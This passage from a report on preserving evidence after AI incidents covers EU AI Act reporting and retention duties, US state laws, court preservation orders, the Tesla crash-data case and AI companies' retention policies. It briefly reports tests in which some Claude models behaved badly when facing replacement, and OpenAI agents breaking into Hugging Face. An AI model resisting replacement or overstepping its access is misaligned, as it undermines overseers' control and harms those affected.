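A rollback made to stop harm therefore probably doesn't breach Article 73, provided the operator keeps a copy of what it replaced. A rollback that overwrites the only copy of the old instructions is much harder to defend. The safest sequence is to copy the prompts, settings, routing rules and agent memory, send the authorities a short notice, and then roll back. Copying should be quick because most of these files are small and the operator normally has the old weights. If people are in danger, the operator should stop the harm first and document what it changed.

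The rule does not cover evidence that disappears by itself, because a provider that lets a cache expire or an agent rewrite its notes overnight has not performed an investigation. However, a provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

### A duty to report before a duty to log

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The European Union's 2026 amendments postponed the part of the Act containing Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. For those 16 or 24 months, a provider may have to report the cause of an incident without having had any duty under the Act to log it.

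It is also uncertain how many providers have to report in the meantime, because the postponed part contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, treats incident reporting as already applicable to AI in a group of regulated products. But under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed part takes effect only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would exempt nearly every high-risk system in use today from Article 73 as well as from the logging rules. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

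The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance settling some of these questions by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 and noted that the draft still contained many placeholders.

The amendments added a stronger power. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system instead of national authorities. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order the company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Its inspectors can also copy records and seal premises, and a company that disobeys can be fined. A retention order could cover routing logs, compiler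 versions and old prompts as well as weights, but it can only preserve what still exists when the company receives it. The AI Office may use information it collects this way only for the purposes of the Act, so a customer who wanted it for a private lawsuit would probably have to get it by other means.

Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately track, document and report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a minimum of five years for keeping the relevant information they gather. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting, and point to its statement that nobody can reconstruct an incident from information gathered only afterwards.

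Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, focus on catastrophic risks from the largest models. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York gives developers 72 hours to report.

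A critical safety incident under the California law is far more serious than a misdirected payment, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the developer to attach logs to the report or to keep them.

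SB 53's one retention rule requires a developer that blacks out parts of a published safety document to keep the full text for five years. The state can later use the full text to check what the developer knew about its risks, but it would not help anyone reconstruct an incident.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law. It required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years after a model's deployment ended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Even under the original wording, the records would have covered tests of the model before release, giving an investigator a useful baseline but no record of the incident. Neither state requires a developer to preserve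 the weights, context or serving software involved in an incident.

### When a court orders a company to stop deleting

A lawsuit can create the duty that these statutes leave out. In US federal courts, a party that reasonably expects litigation must take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take those steps and loses irreplaceable electronic data. The judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the data.

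An operator whose logs expire on schedule, before anyone has complained, has probably not broken a duty to preserve them. That changes once a customer writes to say that the assistant paid a stranger. The customer's letter should list the records to be kept, because an operator asked to preserve "the model" could in good faith save the weights and let the incident's context and routing records expire.

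The best-known order of this kind came in the copyright lawsuit that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people uninvolved in the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI stored no logs of their conversations.

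The continuing obligation ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI could then resume deleting new chats but had to keep those it had already set aside. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein affirmed the order in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99 per cent were irrelevant.

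According to OpenAI, that sample covered conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They therefore predated the May emergency order, and OpenAI had kept them in its ordinary storage. The order may still have preserved relevant evidence, but the dispute over the sample did not depend on it.

A random sample suits the publishers because they want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. It would be nearly useless to the victim of one wrongful payment, who needs the record of a particular conversation. If a service held ten billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would have a 1 in 500 chance of including it. The conversations alone would also not be enough for an exact replay.

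Inspecting evidence on the operator's own machines has risks too. Earlier in the same case, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the experts' search results from one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and original file names, and the publishers said they could no longer use it to work out where their articles had been used to build the models. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested. The risk would be greater for experts inspecting a retired model, because the operator would first have to rebuild a suitable environment for it. The experts would need their own record of each change.

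The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise, so a company that deletes its records could find it harder to defend itself. The directive protects individuals against injury, damage to their property and loss of personal data, so it would not help a company recover £40,000.

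### Crash data that Tesla said it did not have

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, investigators recovered evidence Tesla had said it could not find. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, the car sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.

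The families' lawyers asked for the data for years, and Tesla said it did not have it. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that a hacker working with the plaintiffs found traces of the missing package in a copy of the car's Autopilot computer. Those traces showed that the upload had succeeded, and Tesla then found the data on its own servers. Its lawyers described the failure as a clumsy mistake and denied hiding anything. That month a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

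Static acquisition worked here because deletion had left traces and the plaintiffs' experts had the physical computer. A customer of a hosted AI service has no such device and would depend on the operator to search its own servers. The package was valuable because it recorded what the car had sensed and done at the time, which could not have been recovered from Autopilot's software alone, however well preserved.

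### What a proposed evidence rule would ask

Preserving evidence does not guarantee that a court will admit it. US federal courts already have a suitable procedure for weight files. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, normally by comparing hashes. Neither the certificate nor the hash shows that those files were used to answer the request under investigation.

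Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, and the same evidence would require an expert if a person gave it. The court could admit the evidence only if it met the standards for expert testimony in Rule 702. The output would have to help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

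The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. A new evidence rule also needs approval from several judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. Even if Rule 707 passed every stage, it could not take effect before December 2027.

In the invoice case, the rule would probably not affect the log of the payment command, because the customer would offer it to show what the assistant did, and nobody would be relying on the assistant's opinion. But if a party presents 1,000 replays as proof that the model pays strangers 3 per cent of the time, that is a scientific measurement. The party would have to show that the context was complete, that the software was close enough to Tuesday's, and that there were enough runs. Rule 702 already requires this if an expert presents the replays.

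The draft note to Rule 707 suggests considering whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, and whether opponents and independent researchers have had enough access to test it. A model's own explanation of why it paid would be open to challenge for lack of validation, and replays that only the operator can run would be open to challenge for lack of outside access.

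### What AI companies promise to keep

Anthropic has made the clearest promise about weights. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models.

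Anthropic made this promise for reasons other than incident investigation, including users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, the possible welfare of the models themselves, and tests in which some Claude models behaved badly when facing replacement. The promise would also help investigators, because the model from an old incident should still exist. But it gives outsiders no right to examine the model, and it lasts only as long as the company, so a bankruptcy could end it.

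Anthropic's commitment also covers only the weights, not the matching compiler, routing rules, filters or accelerator types. The faults that degraded Claude in August 2025 were in those parts. The commitment doesn't cover system prompts either, but Anthropic publishes dated versions of the ones for its consumer apps. Customers who build their own assistants write their own prompts and have to keep the old versions themselves.

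Keeping a model in service preserves more than storing its files does. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but left it available to paying subscribers, so people can still test it without rebuilding anything. But the servers behind it can change, so anyone testing Opus 3 today is running the old weights on current software.

Other large developers mostly promise customers notice before retiring a model. In 2025, the retirement pages of OpenAI and Google listed when a model would stop accepting requests and which one to use instead, but did not commit either company to keeping the weights. OpenAI also offers dated versions of many models, which makes it easier to establish which version a customer requested. Anyone can keep the published files of open models such as Llama or Kimi, but not the changes a particular service makes to them.

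AI companies usually promise to delete conversations rather than preserve them, because they compete on how quickly they delete. In late 2025, OpenAI generally kept business customers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Google kept requests sent through its Gemini developer service for 55 days. Anthropic cut its standard period for such logs from 30 days to seven in September 2025. All three allowed exceptions, for example where the law required longer storage. Under a seven-day policy, an investigator who arrives three days after an incident has four days left to get the text, although the weights that produced it may be kept for decades.
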